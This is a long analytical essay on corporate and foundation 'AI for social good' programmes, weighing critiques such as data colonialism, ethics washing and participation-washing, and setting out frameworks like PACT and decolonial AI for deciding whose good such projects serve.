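Flood forecasting, which began with a pilot around Patna, India, in 2018, is the best-known part of Google's own work. Google gives the title of its *Towards a world where no one is surprised by a natural disaster* as its guiding aim, and it delivers warnings through products that billions of people use. That aim is a clearer standard than a count of grants, because someone could ask families after a flood whether they had known it was coming. A warning does not by itself make a family safe, because they also need somewhere to go and a way to get there. Families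 without a phone may not get the warning at all.

Google.org now funds its work under other names. It focuses on knowledge and skills, scientific progress, and stronger communities. Its programmes include an AI Opportunity Fund, joint efforts on wildfires and food security, and a training scheme for organisations that use generative AI. Some of the money goes to teaching people, such as rural jobseekers, to use AI, rather than to using AI to solve a problem for them.

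### From seven principles to three

Google announced the contest shortly after withdrawing from bidding for a US military cloud contract. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, presented the contest alongside the ethical principles that the company had adopted that June, as AI Business (2018) reported. The first of the seven principles was that AI should "be socially beneficial", and the second was that it should avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. Google also listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Dean stressed at the launch event that Google would not pursue these applications, according to Ubergizmo (2018).

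In February 2025 Google replaced the seven principles with three: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The company still promises to go ahead where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, which was its test of social benefit in 2018. Avoiding unfair bias is now part of a longer sentence about testing and safeguards. Google also replaced the list of forbidden applications with a general commitment to human oversight, international law and human rights.

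The change matters for uses that help some people and hurt others, but makes no difference for flood warnings. The 2018 version ruled out a few uses whatever their benefits, much as the stricter Oxford definition of social good rules out any project that creates a new harm. Under the 2025 version, nearly everything depends on how the company itself weighs benefits against risks.

### IBM, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation

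IBM's Science for Social Good, announced in 2017, mainly gave charities its researchers' time. IBM scientists worked with student and postdoctoral fellows on problems that partner organisations brought to them. Some of the people who worked on social good at IBM also worked on fairness. Kush Varshney, one of the initiative's founding directors, helped create the AI Fairness 360 toolkit.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, launched Claude for Nonprofits in December 2025. The programme offers charities discounts of up to 75% on some paid plans and a free training course. The charities become customers and decide for themselves how to use the model, so Anthropic doesn't have to choose between projects.

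The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced on 1 October in *Supporting Communities* (2026) that it would give $50 million to 163 non-profits in 35 American states and Washington, DC, an average of about $307,000 each. This was the second round of the People-First AI Fund, after another $50 million in 2025. The recipients provide community services, run arts and cultural organisations, or report local news.

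Two terms set the fund apart. Its grants are unrestricted, so a recipient can spend the money on salaries or rent. They are also "product-agnostic", so recipients can use any company's AI or none. A housing charity could spend a year finding out whether its tenants want a chatbot, conclude that they don't, and keep the grant. If the grant were cloud credit instead, the charity couldn't spend it on its other work.

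This freedom makes success harder to define. The foundation wants recipients to "explore how AI can strengthen their work", but a charity can explore AI without improving its work. The strongest result in the announcement comes from the Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina, which helps schools claim public money for pupils' mental health care. With AI doing some of the office work, its partner schools doubled their revenue from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and three times as many students received care. Care for more students is close to a real social benefit. But the institute also helped the schools in other ways, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of its software from the effect of its advice.

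The main terms compare as follows:

| Programme | What it gives | Who chooses the projects | What it reports as success | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI for Earth | Mostly Azure credit and training; later some cash | Microsoft, sometimes with a partner | Number of grants and countries | Its data platform continues, free and paid |
| Microsoft's AI for Good Lab | Data scientists' time, credit, some cash | Microsoft, with co-funders for some calls | Accuracy, speed, partners' own goals | Active, with six branches |
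| Google's AI Impact Challenge | $25 million, coaching, credit, training | Google, from open applications | Number and range of proposals | Over; Google.org has newer AI funds |
| Google's flood forecasting | Free warnings | Google, with governments and other partners | Accuracy and reach; nobody "surprised" | Active |
| OpenAI's People-First AI Fund | Unrestricted cash | OpenAI Foundation | Recipients' own progress | Second round, 163 grants |

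In every case, the company or its foundation picks the recipients. Partners choose what to propose and, to varying degrees, how to spend what they get.

### Where fairness sits

Fairness is much more prominent in the movement's ethical literature than in these programmes. Kshirsagar and colleagues end their account with eleven lessons, and none of them is about comparing results for different groups of people. They list "model bias" with privacy and attacks on the model as technical problems to explain to partners. Some of the lessons, such as testing a model in places that weren't in its training data, would still help to uncover bias. The subject matter partly explains why fairness gets little attention, since a model that counts cattle from space has no protected groups to compare.

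Microsoft does a lot of work on fairness elsewhere, including the Fairlearn toolkit. Its health programme made reducing health inequity one of three aims. That aim concerns who gets help, not whether a model is equally accurate for everyone. The tool for premature babies is meant for clinics with no eye specialist. It could reach those clinics and still miss more cases there than in the hospitals that supplied the training videos.

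Google similarly separated fairness from social good in its publications. Google Research's *Looking Back at Google's Research Efforts in 2018* covers fairness work, such as reducing gender bias in Google Translate, before the heading "AI for Social Good". The section under that heading opens with flood prediction. Both subjects appeared in the principles, which applied to all of Google's AI, and in the contest. The seventh lesson from the contest was that applicants "want to prioritize responsibility but don't know how". Google had staff with this expertise, and charities could have used their help at least as much as the translation team could.

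The separation has some advantages. Specialists can write one toolkit for banks, hospitals and charities, whereas a small laboratory with dozens of partners could hardly employ an expert on every kind of discrimination. A central office with authority over the whole company can also stop a project that the project's own team is too enthusiastic to stop. Companies may do more of this internal review than their publications show, because blog posts about individual projects rarely mention it.

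Even so, a specialist in another department can't easily catch the most serious kind of mistake. For example, to notice the fault in the hospital algorithm that predicted spending, someone had to know both what the programme was for and how different patients use hospitals. In the Microsoft lab's arrangement, the partner knows the programme and the engineers know the model, so they have to audit the model while they are still working together. After the handover, the partner would have to do it alone.

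The form of a gift also affects whether a charity can check its model for bias. Suppose a charity gets $50,000 of cloud credit to predict which families will run short of food. It can train the model hundreds of times, but it can't use the credit to send interviewers to villages missing from its data or to ask 500 families which ethnic group they belong to. These steps in a bias audit need the most labour and the least computing. An unrestricted grant like the OpenAI Foundation's could pay for them, but the charity chooses how to spend it and may not know that it needs an audit. A funder could solve this fairly cheaply by setting aside part of each grant, in cash, for checking whose needs the model predicts poorly, and by lending the charity someone from its fairness team while the project is being planned.

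## Do company programmes serve society or the company?

A grant of cloud credit gives a charity computing power and the company a new user. Critics in the social sciences have focused on the company's gain. They accuse technology companies of using social-good programmes to collect data and customers, of redefining social problems to suit their products, of improving the reputation of harmful businesses, and of influencing what people may say at events they sponsor.

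### Data and customers

Magalhães and Couldry (2021) make the most sweeping accusation in *Giving by Taking Away*. They studied 18 projects and initiatives at Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, mainly through the companies' own websites, reports and patent applications, and concluded that the projects are part of *data colonialism*. By this they mean that companies are rearranging social life to extract as much valuable data from it as possible, as European empires once seized land. They also object to companies in one part of the world deciding how everybody else's social problems should be understood.

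Their evidence about money is more specific. Facebook's privacy policy for its charity "Donate" button allowed the company to use donors' payment details and transaction history in the interest of a "profitable service". Amazon invited developers to build socially useful apps that people could use only through its Alexa assistant. IBM boasted that its social-good work had produced nine pending patents. In 2020 the attorney general of New Mexico accused Google of using its free school software to track children's locations and searches and to mine their email for advertising. Google called the claims "factually wrong".

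Some of these examples are weaker than others, since a complaint may not be upheld and a pending patent may never earn anything. Magalhães and Couldry found that all the projects served as marketing, but they showed ties to products or patents in only some of them. They also left out purely environmental projects, so their findings don't cover most of AI for Earth. "Data colonialism" would be an odd description of a programme that counts trees from space, since data about trees isn't personal.

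The accusation about customers fits AI for Earth much better, because its first grants were credit for Microsoft's own cloud. Suppose a charity receives $100,000 of credit over two years and uses it to build a system. When the credit runs out, the system costs $20,000 a year to run, and moving it to a rival's cloud would take an engineer three months. If the charity stays with Microsoft, it will have paid the company $100,000 after five more years. The gift also cost Microsoft less than $100,000, because the list price of computing includes a profit.

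One reply is that the charity in this example got seven years' use of a system for the price of five. A company's mixed motives don't cancel the benefit to others, so a family that leaves home after a flood warning from Google is just as safe if Google also wanted publicity.

That reply is correct but incomplete, because a company's motive still helps to predict what it will do when its interest and the public's diverge. Microsoft closed the free workspace attached to its Planetary Computer and now sells a professional version. Evidence is missing on what happens to grantees afterwards. Microsoft's grant totals don't show how many recipients became paying customers, how much they pay, or how many abandoned their systems when the credit ended.

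### Problems that fit the product

In the Argentine province of Salta, Microsoft worked with the government on Project Horus, which was meant to predict which girls would become pregnant and which children would leave school. It relied on "permanent" monitoring of poor women and children. One of its creators said it was almost 90% accurate in a pilot. Magalhães and Couldry ask what happens to the other 10%, and why anyone should prefer this to good schools, well-paid teachers and access to contraception.

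The question about the other 10% is the weaker one, because good schools fail some children too. The accuracy figure means little anyway, because if one girl in ten became pregnant, a model that flagged nobody would be right 90% of the time. The other question is harder to answer. Microsoft could supply a prediction but not contraception, and a government that partners with a software company is likely to end up treating teenage pregnancy as something to predict. But Magalhães and Couldry don't show that Salta cut other services to pay for the model, so it might have been added to them.

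Magalhães and Couldry are more generous to Facebook's tool for finding posts by people at risk of suicide. If Facebook sets a low threshold for review, its staff must read many harmless posts, but with a high one they will miss people in danger. Facebook chose to hire more reviewers. Magalhães and Couldry call this ethically defensible and accept that many users probably benefited, but they think the company could arguably have saved more lives by funding local helplines. They don't estimate how many lives either option would save.

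Espinoza and Aronczyk (2021) make a similar argument about climate change in *Who benefits from data for good*. They interviewed organisers of Big Data for Climate Action, a UN-backed competition, and the companies that "donated" data to it. Technology, retail, finance and telecoms firms gave teams of scientists access to anonymised records of their customers' activity, and the scientists proposed ways to use the records.

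The organisers had presented climate change to the companies as a "neutral" problem, less political than disaster relief. They also presented it as safer for business, because people would find data collection for the environment less intrusive. By taking part, companies could also associate themselves with the UN and show off what their data could do. Earlier reports from UN Global Pulse, the UN's data laboratory, and the World Economic Forum had argued that fear of the "misuse" of data should not overshadow the risk of "missed uses". Espinoza and Aronczyk conclude that such projects do more to keep mass data collection politically acceptable than to help the environment. Once people accept that policy needs this kind of evidence, the solution to a global problem always seems to include collecting more data.

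The interviews are good evidence of why companies took part. They can't support the comparison, because Espinoza and Aronczyk chose not to assess whether the proposals were any good, and they grant that some were interesting. The most damaging fact they report is that the companies shared the data for only four months, far too short for anyone to influence climate policy with it. A company whose main aim was to reduce emissions would presumably have left the data available for longer.

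Humanitarian chatbots are an example of a product introduced before anyone had established a need for it. For *Nonhuman humanitarianism*, Madianou (2021) interviewed 45 people, including aid workers, donors, developers and business representatives, and attended 12 industry events and hackathons. Her main commercial example is Karim, a psychotherapy chatbot that the Californian start-up X2AI launched in 2016 for Syrian refugees in Lebanon. X2AI reportedly tried it on 60 people, mostly men and boys, in a country with over a million Syrian refugees. Karim was a pared-down version of Tess, a chatbot that supplements the work of human therapists, but the refugees used Karim without therapists. The project brought X2AI coverage in the *New Yorker* and the *Guardian*, and one of Madianou's interviewees called such projects "essentially advertising for companies".

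Madianou also tested a chatbot that the World Food Programme had tried out in two refugee camps in Kenya. On 2 December 2020, it gave 27 May as the date of the next food payment. When she asked why people in the two camps received different amounts, it replied that it didn't understand. In one of the camps, fewer than 20% of households had a phone. A current language model would understand the question, but someone would still have to keep the dates correct, and families without phones still couldn't use it.

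This case is an imperfect example of a company programme, because the World Food Programme is a UN agency and had its own reason to want a chatbot, to save money. Madianou also wasn't trying to evaluate the chatbots systematically. According to Mesa Vélez (2025) in *Beyond Digital Solutionism*, Madianou's later book, *Technocolonialism*, draws on a decade of research and extends the argument to biometric systems and other technology.

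One good reply to this accusation is that organisations sometimes notice a bad fit and act on it. The UN's refugee agency developed a chatbot with Facebook for its office in Jordan, found legal and data-protection problems in the pilot, and withdrew it. Google publicly told applicants to its AI Impact Challenge that machine learning isn't always the right answer, which suggests that selling machine learning wasn't its only aim.

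In the same review of applications, Google suggested that funders help collect data where it is scarce. Magalhães and Couldry see this as a call to monitor the poor, and point out that Google mentions privacy risks without proposing firm limits. But a model trained without data on poor people will often serve them badly, as the poverty maps did in some rural areas, so making models less biased requires some extra data collection. The important questions are who controls the data and whether people can refuse, and a company that benefits from the collection is badly placed to settle them alone.

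### A good name for a harmful business

Abu-Elyounes and Gentelet define *ethics washing* as activity that is meant to look ethical but has a commercial or political motive. They distinguish it from *ethics lobbying*, in which companies promote voluntary principles to weaken or avoid binding laws. *The Perils of ‘Tech for Good’ Lie in its Politics of Helping*, a commentary on technology companies' humanitarian work, argues that this work is partly an attempt to outweigh unjust business practices, such as the treatment of workers in poor countries.

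The contrast is sharpest in Microsoft's environmental work. In February 2019, while AI for Earth was giving out grants, Microsoft and ExxonMobil announced that the oil company would use Microsoft's cloud and machine learning in the Permian Basin, the largest American oilfield. ExxonMobil said this could help raise production by as much as 50,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025. If all of that were oil, burning it would release about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, at 0.43 tonnes a barrel. The net increase in emissions would be smaller, because some of this oil would replace oil from other producers. Still, no environmental benefit that Microsoft reported from AI for Earth's grants comes close to 8 million tonnes a year.

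Google responded differently to the same criticism. After Greenpeace published a report on oil companies' cloud contracts in May 2020, Google said it would no longer build custom AI tools for extracting oil and gas, but it didn't promise to stop selling oil companies ordinary cloud services.

Data centres are a larger part of Microsoft's and Google's business than oil contracts. In its 2025 sustainability report, Microsoft said its energy use had risen by 168% since 2020 and its total emissions by 23.4%. In its 2025 environmental report, Google reported emissions of 11.5 million tonnes, about 50% more than in 2019. Its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than the year before, although the emissions from that electricity fell by 12% because more of it came from clean sources. These figures end in 2024, before much of the recent construction.

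Very little of this electricity goes to social-good projects, so it would be unfair to blame them for the increase. Critics complain that the projects draw attention away from it. Abeba Birhane, the cognitive scientist who spoke at the ITU's 2025 summit, goes further. Interviewed in *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025), she listed the energy and water that data centres consume, the use of people's data without their consent, and the low pay of the workers who label it. She found it "really difficult to see how generative AI can be a net positive". Her judgement is about generative AI, and a small model that recognises animals in photographs raises few of these problems.

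Companies reply that their products save more emissions than they cause. Google estimated that five of its products, including thermostats and a feature that suggests fuel-saving routes, helped users avoid 26 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, more than twice its own total. Small savings by hundreds of millions of users do add up, but the estimate depends on what Google assumes people would have done otherwise. The savings also come from widely used products, so they aren't evidence that a grant programme is worthwhile.

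The critics also lack evidence. If these programmes are meant to improve a company's image, the improvement should be measurable, but critics mostly infer it from the publicity. Public willingness to rely on AI fell between 2022 and 2024 in the countries that Gillespie and colleagues could compare. Any reassurance from the programmes did not prevent that decline, though willingness might have fallen further without them.

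### The keynote in Geneva

The best-documented dispute over what people may say took place at the ITU's AI for Good summit on 8 July 2025. Birhane was about to give a keynote on AI for Social Good as "the new face of technosolutionism", the habit of treating social problems as technical ones. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, writes that she had submitted an abstract over a month in advance and her slides a week in advance. Two hours before the talk, the organisers told her to change it substantially or withdraw.

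Birhane and the organisers went through the slides together. She removed references to Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and took out a slide about Meta's alleged use of illegally downloaded data. She refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. According to her interview with Goudarzi, the organisers offered to let her keep it if she added hundreds of other logos, so that it would not incriminate those companies in particular. When she still refused, they told her she couldn't speak. About ten minutes later they changed their minds, and she gave the talk with the slide included. She adds that the first five or six minutes are missing from the online video and that nobody has told her why.

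The ITU did not deny asking for cuts, but told Coda Story that "all speakers are welcome to share their personal viewpoints" about technology's role in society.

The organisers very likely demanded changes, but it is less clear whether sponsors were behind them. Microsoft and Amazon sponsor the summit, but Birhane doesn't report that any company complained. The organisers may have acted to please sponsors without being asked, and they may also have had other reasons. A UN agency answers to governments, which could explain the cuts about Gaza and Israel, and any organiser might worry about a lawsuit over a slide that links named companies to war crimes. The offer about the logos fits both the legal worry and a wish to protect sponsors. The ITU's short statement didn't give its own account of that morning, which could have helped people decide between these explanations.

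In the ITU's defence, it invited Birhane, a well-known critic, to give a keynote, and she did eventually present her harshest slide on the main stage. She says the organisers had asked her every year to join a panel, so they evidently didn't want to exclude her. A month's notice of her topic would also have given them time to cancel the talk quietly.

Birhane concludes from her count of main-stage speakers that industry overwhelmingly shapes what "good" means at the summit. Industry was the largest group, with 37 of the 82 speakers, but it did not have a majority, and another 37 came from outside industry, universities and civil society. The civil society figure of only three speakers supports her conclusion better than the industry figure does.

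Sponsors can also influence a field without censoring anyone's work. Aula and Bowles divide the academic literature on "for good" initiatives into four kinds and find that most of it promotes the initiatives. Researchers in company laboratories wrote many of the early promotional papers. Aula and Bowles suggest studying whether corporate and philanthropic money is displacing approaches that draw on social science, but they have not yet found that it is. No company stopped the critics discussed here from publishing their work in respected journals.

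### Would the work happen anyway?

One reply to all four accusations is that open data and models remain available after the sponsor loses interest. The fairness toolkits that IBM and Microsoft started support this, because people outside the two companies can keep improving them. The Planetary Computer is a less certain case, because Microsoft still hosts the free catalogue, and few charities could store that much data if Microsoft stopped.

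The second is that nobody else would fund some of the work. This is plausible for tools in languages with few paying customers, or for a charity that needs an experienced engineer for six months but could not match a technology company's salary. But foundations paid for the Chicago fellowship and contribute to LINGUA Africa, so companies are not the only source of money.

Google is well placed to test the claim, because it turned down nearly all the proposals to its AI Impact Challenge. If it published what happened to the 50 or so rejected proposals that came closest to winning, anyone could see how many found funding elsewhere. If most did, the contest mainly changed which funder got credit for the projects. If most were abandoned instead, Google's money made the difference for the winners. Google's published review describes the applications but doesn't follow up the rejected ones.

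### Tests that would tell the difference

A programme designed mainly to help charities should differ in some visible ways from one designed mainly to win customers and good press, even though nobody can observe a company's motives. The most useful test is whether the programme's conditions require the company to give something up for little in return.

The simplest test of a company programme is whether a recipient can spend the grant on a rival's product. Another is whether the recipient can decide not to use AI at all. Free data can also attract paying customers, so a better test than openness is whether the data and models work equally well on another company's machines. Publishing failures is probably the hardest test to fake. A company that only wanted publicity would have no reason to announce that 40 of its 100 grants achieved nothing, but other charities would find that information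 very useful.

The table applies these tests to AI for Earth and to the OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund.

| Test | AI for Earth | People-First AI Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Can recipients buy from a rival? | Not with the early grants; partly with later ones that included cash | Yes |
| Can they decide against using AI? | No | Yes |
| Do the results work without the sponsor? | Yes for the open data, if users have their own computers | The recipient decides, since the money is unrestricted |
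| Does the sponsor publish failures? | Its reports mostly gave numbers of grants | Too early to say for the grants of October 2026 |

AI for Earth seems to have served both society and Microsoft, on terms that favoured Microsoft at first and later became more generous. The People-First AI Fund does clearly better on the first two tests, but it also serves OpenAI's interests. OpenAI gains goodwill from local organisations across the country, and it benefits if people everywhere get used to AI, even if they try another company's product first.

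Some of those organisations report local news, which allows a more demanding test of the foundation's sincerity. A newsroom funded by the foundation may one day have a story about an OpenAI data centre harming its town's water supply. If it publishes the story and the foundation funds the newsroom again, that would be better evidence of sincerity than anything in the terms of the grant.

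## Who decides what counts as good, and who is left out?

Companies and foundations choose which social-good projects to fund, and researchers choose which ones to write about. The people a project aims to help often have no part in either choice, and many papers don't say who or where those people are.

### Good for nowhere in particular

In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles surveyed 112 papers from 2015 to 2026 on AI *agents* for social good. An agent plans, coordinates or acts towards a goal instead of only making a prediction. Of the 112 papers, 82 (73%) named no place at all. The researchers then grouped the papers by the SDGs they addressed:

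| Goals | Named any place, or claimed to be global | Named a specific country, city, region or population |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty, hunger and health | 14 of 38 (37%) | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| Environment, water, energy and cities | 10 of 25 (40%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| Institutions and social policy | 6 of 47 (13%) | 0 of 47 |

The zero is the most striking figure because institutions vary so much between countries. An agent that checks drug doses could work much the same way in Kenya and Peru, but one that helps people appeal a welfare decision has to follow a particular country's law.

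The zero also depends on how the papers were grouped. The researchers grouped each paper with several goals by its lowest-numbered goal. One of the 39 papers on Goal 16 (peace, justice and strong institutions) did name a specific place, so they must have counted it in another group. When they moved sustainable cities into the institutional group, 3 of that group's 64 papers named a specific place, while none of the 8 remaining environmental papers did. The text also reports 14 papers that name a specific place, but the groups add up to 9. The contrast in the broader column is more reliable because it held under every grouping they tried.

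Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, did much of the coding. Each read the titles and abstracts of 177 candidate papers with the same instructions, and they agreed 87% of the time on whether a paper named a place. One researcher then coded 50 papers without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with GPT-4o about place on 70% of them. The sample deliberately included many papers on which the models had disagreed, so agreement on the rest was probably higher. The researchers also checked by hand whether each of the 112 papers named any place, but they describe no such check of the figures on real-world use.

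Only 28 papers (25%) reported any real-world test, and 5 (4.5%) reported use in the field. Papers that named a place were hardly more likely to report a test than those that didn't (29% compared with 25%).

Relying on abstracts probably makes the field look worse than it is. If a paper described a trial in a Leeds benefits office only on page six, the models would have recorded no location or trial for it. Nemkova and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measured how researchers present their work. How they present it still matters because funders and other researchers often read only the abstract.

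### What partner organisations want

A team can name the district its project is meant to help without asking anyone who lives there. Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Come to us first*, therefore asked staff at partner organisations how much say they had. They emailed 50 organisations that had worked on social-good AI projects, and 14 replied. Through these replies and further introductions, they interviewed 16 people about 14 projects, for about an hour each, between August and October 2023. The interviewees worked for charities, international bodies and government agencies, in fields from farming to refugee aid.

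Funders had the most power. They influenced which problem a partnership worked on, what kind of solution it tried and how long it lasted. One organisation offered a technology company several ideas, and the company did not choose the one the organisation cared about most. The grant paid for three months of help from a student team, which built a model to analyse policy documents. The work led to a publication, but the money ran out before anyone could use the model.

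Technical teams often got what they wanted from a project when their partners didn't. An organisation working on an Indigenous language wanted the community to use its model, but the project produced academic papers instead. The same organisation had been unsure whether to lead a grant application, because its university partner had a better record of winning funding.

The partners also did a lot of work. One had to measure grass at about a thousand points to train a model to assess grassland from satellite data. Technical support ended after a year with no usable product. In a maternal health project, staff had to gain the trust of women who feared that a request for their phone number was a scam.

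Only two of the 14 projects reached deployment, a chatbot for farmers and a system that helped government agencies detect misinformation during elections. The second used linear regression, one of the simplest statistical methods. Interviewees wanted technical teams to consult them before choosing a problem, share leadership, and train the staff who would run the system. Both deployed projects met all three conditions.

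Two successes can't show that the conditions caused them. According to the interviewees, their organisations had started seven of the 14 projects. Two of those seven reached deployment, and none of the other seven did. With so few projects, that difference could easily be chance, and five of the projects the organisations started still stalled.

The study also leaves out the people these organisations serve. A project manager in Geneva may know little more about daily life in a refugee camp than an engineer does. Lin and colleagues found that even inside the organisations, the staff closest to the daily work had more realistic expectations of AI but less influence over whether to adopt it.

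### How funders write their calls

Three of the same researchers then studied funders, with two new colleagues. *Funding AI for Good* (Lin, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) analysed 19 calls for proposals and 16 grant announcements from 23 funders, covering about $410 million. All the funders had their headquarters in the global North, although many of the programmes were for projects in Africa and other poorer regions.

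When funders mentioned communities in their calls at all, they mostly asked applicants to consult them late in the project. Google, for example, asked applicants to its AI Impact Challenge to identify the partners and experts they would need for "implementation". By that stage a team has usually settled on its problem and method. The typical grant lasted 18 months, and most funders offered nothing for maintenance afterwards. Technical training was common, but none of the documents mentioned training in how to work with a community.

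The Wellcome Trust, a British health charity, improved its prizes for research on young people's mental health after the first, open to teams in Britain and South Africa, attracted fewer South African applications than it expected. Wellcome asked for feedback and gave the African Population and Health Research Center a leading part in designing and running the next prize. That prize allowed more time, required each team to include people who had experienced mental health problems, and put such a person on the selection panel.

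Lin and colleagues studied what funders wrote, so they can't say whether Wellcome's second prize led to better projects. Funders may not know either. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that dedicated funding for AI in development is $350 million to $600 million a year, concentrated in about a dozen institutions. As far as its authors know, none of these institutions requires independent evaluation as a condition of a grant. Funders therefore hear about results mainly from grantees, who may want another grant.

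### Asking people what they want to be able to do

In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) propose that the affected community should decide whether a project is good. To guide that decision, they use the *capabilities approach* of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. In this approach, a *capability* is a real opportunity to achieve a *functioning*, which is something a person does or is, such as working or being healthy.

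Suppose a woman has a legal right to free treatment, but the clinic is a day's walk away and she can't leave her children. She lacks the capability to get the treatment she has a right to. Capabilities depend on a person's health and skills, on resources such as money, and on surroundings such as roads, laws and family customs. An AI system can improve or worsen any of these.

Bondi and colleagues want projects to expand people's capabilities and make those capabilities more equal, with priority for the people who have the fewest. They object to simply adding up a project's benefits and subtracting its harms, because a large gain for the majority can hide a serious loss for a small group.

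Their method, named PACT, is a set of questions that a team keeps asking from the first meeting to the final evaluation. They avoided questions with a yes-or-no answer so that nobody could treat the list as a form to tick. Some of the researchers had helped to run two workshops on tuberculosis in Mumbai, which quickly identified needs that AI researchers alone would have missed. An invented project growing out of such a workshop might go like this:

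1. **Who is affected?** The Mumbai workshops brought together charities, health officials, companies and researchers. That list doesn't mention patients, so the team has to find some, including migrant workers with no fixed address.
2. **What do they want to be able to do?** The engineers had planned to predict who would miss a dose. Patients explain that the clinic opens only during working hours, and that a reminder call at work could reveal their illness. They want to finish treatment without losing their jobs.
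3. **Whose wishes come first?** Day labourers have the most to lose, so the team starts with them. Keeping a job is also what philosophers call a *fertile* functioning, because it secures others. Wages pay for food and rent, which help a patient recover.
4. **On what terms do they take part?** The patients' representatives get paid and can end the project. Everyone agrees in advance who will maintain the system after the researchers leave.
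5. **Did it work?** The team builds a model that forecasts demand for evening appointments, and tries it at one clinic. Patients judge it by whether they finished treatment and kept their jobs, and by whether anyone's illness became known.

At the second step, the group might also conclude that the clinic should stay open until nine instead of using a model. For SAHELI, ARMMAN's experts decided what counted as engagement. Under PACT, the team would have asked mothers what they wanted from the calls.

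The last step is the hardest. Bondi and colleagues admit that capabilities are difficult to measure, and they don't recommend a particular method. Patients can say whether they kept their jobs, but not whether they would have kept them without the new appointments, so the team would still need to compare them with similar patients at another clinic.

### Should good AI shift power?

Under PACT, researchers may still hold the grant and decide whom to invite. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, call for a larger change. They use *coloniality* to mean patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and say these patterns can appear in AI for Good. They argue that development projects often fail because outsiders treat communities as passive recipients of help. They want to replace benevolence with solidarity, so that communities own the systems they use and can challenge or reverse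 them.

They support this with cases of powerful organisations testing technology on people with less protection. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection was weaker there than in Britain. In New Zealand, the government's predictive models for child welfare first targeted Māori, who have long experienced institutional racism. The New Zealand case is closer to AI for Social Good, because protecting children is a worthy aim and a government could sincerely present such a model as help.

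Mohamed and colleagues also want those at the centre to learn from those at the edge, which they call *reverse tutelage*. One of their examples is a program that scores online comments for toxicity. People affected by it exposed its limitations, and later versions improved.

Bondi and colleagues describe a similar argument by Pratyusha Kalluri, who asks researchers to consider how a system shifts power. A welfare office could use its records to build a model that flags suspicious claims. Somebody could use the same records to build a tool that helps claimants find and appeal against wrong decisions. Each might have equal error rates across groups, but only the second gives claimants more power over the office.

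Knowing who controls a project isn't enough to tell whether it does good. Google's flood warnings can help families who have no control over the service. A decolonial critic could reply that Google can also withdraw the warnings without asking those families. That is a good reason to want local control, but local control doesn't guarantee a good result, because a local government can also run a bad model.

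Mohamed and colleagues themselves warn against some of these mistakes, saying that decolonial theory can reduce the world to "West and the rest" and that its supporters can end up speaking for the oppressed. Dividing the world this way can miss local inequalities, since the people with power over a poor family in an Indian village may be its neighbours.

The argument is most useful when it leads to questions with clear answers, such as who holds the data, who can switch the system off and who receives the money. One call in the funding study gave priority to proposals that would send at least 80% of the grant to institutions in low- and middle-income countries, and anyone with access to the accounts can check whether the money went there.

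### The cost of taking part

Participation takes time that small charities may not have. If one of a charity's four full-time employees spends two days a week on a project's meetings, data and reports, the charity gives up a tenth of its staff time. Bondi and colleagues concede that their approach takes far more time and money than AI research usually does. They add that universities reward researchers for publishing quickly, which makes slow work risky for students and junior staff.

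One way to address exclusion is to pay the people involved. Bondi and colleagues want compensation for everyone who contributes, and authorship or other credit for those who significantly shape the work. In their study of funders, Lin and colleagues recommend paying for the months it takes to build a relationship, before anyone has chosen a problem. Leaving partners out can also harm the project itself. In the earlier interviews, a humanitarian project manager told Lin and colleagues that a platform built to please its funder may never work in the field, because nobody else wants it in that form.

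These replies work well for a project that will last years. They are weaker in an emergency, when a month of meetings could lead to deaths and money can't quickly give an overworked nurse more time. A relief agency could hold the discussions before the next flood, and a team with a harmless, easily reversible tool could consult fewer people than a team deciding who gets food.

### Participation for show

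A company can also hold a focus group for publicity and then build what it had already planned. Sloane and colleagues warned against such "participation-washing" in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They distinguish participation as *work*, as *consultation* and as *justice*. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives examples of each. Participation is work when a company trains a model on people's data, sometimes without asking or paying them. A one-off focus group is consultation. Justice requires a lasting relationship in which the community helps decide whether and how to build a system.

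Consultation seems to be the norm in participatory AI. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers and found more consultation than collaboration or ownership, according to a summary by Lin and colleagues. *Going public* (2023) reports interviews with people at commercial AI laboratories. Two interviewees raised participation-washing themselves, and two said that companies often bring in subject experts instead of ordinary members of the public.

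Even sincere organisers have a lot of influence over participatory projects. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) examines the "brokers" who run these projects and whose decisions shape them. It looks at projects that other researchers regard as successful, so participation isn't always a sham. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) suggest asking who mainly benefits from participation.

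Sloane and colleagues propose a shared database of failed participation efforts, so that later teams can learn from them. For a single project, an outsider could ask what changed because of the community's advice, and whether the community could have stopped the work. If nothing changed and the community couldn't have stopped it, the consultation was probably for show.

### When the community disagrees

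A community rarely has one opinion. Bondi and colleagues imagine a vote on a polluting factory beside a river, which most residents favour but which would badly harm the people living at the site. They reject a simple majority vote here because no one's basic capabilities should be sacrificed for somebody else's welfare. They prefer discussion aimed at decisions everyone can reasonably accept. Taiwan's vTaiwan programme does this for legislation, using software that searches for points of agreement between opposing groups.

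Discussion may still leave people with different rankings, and combining them is harder than it looks. Suppose three people rank three food banks that could receive a delivery:

- Asha prefers North, then South, then East.
- Ben prefers South, then East, then North.
- Chitra prefers East, then North, then South.

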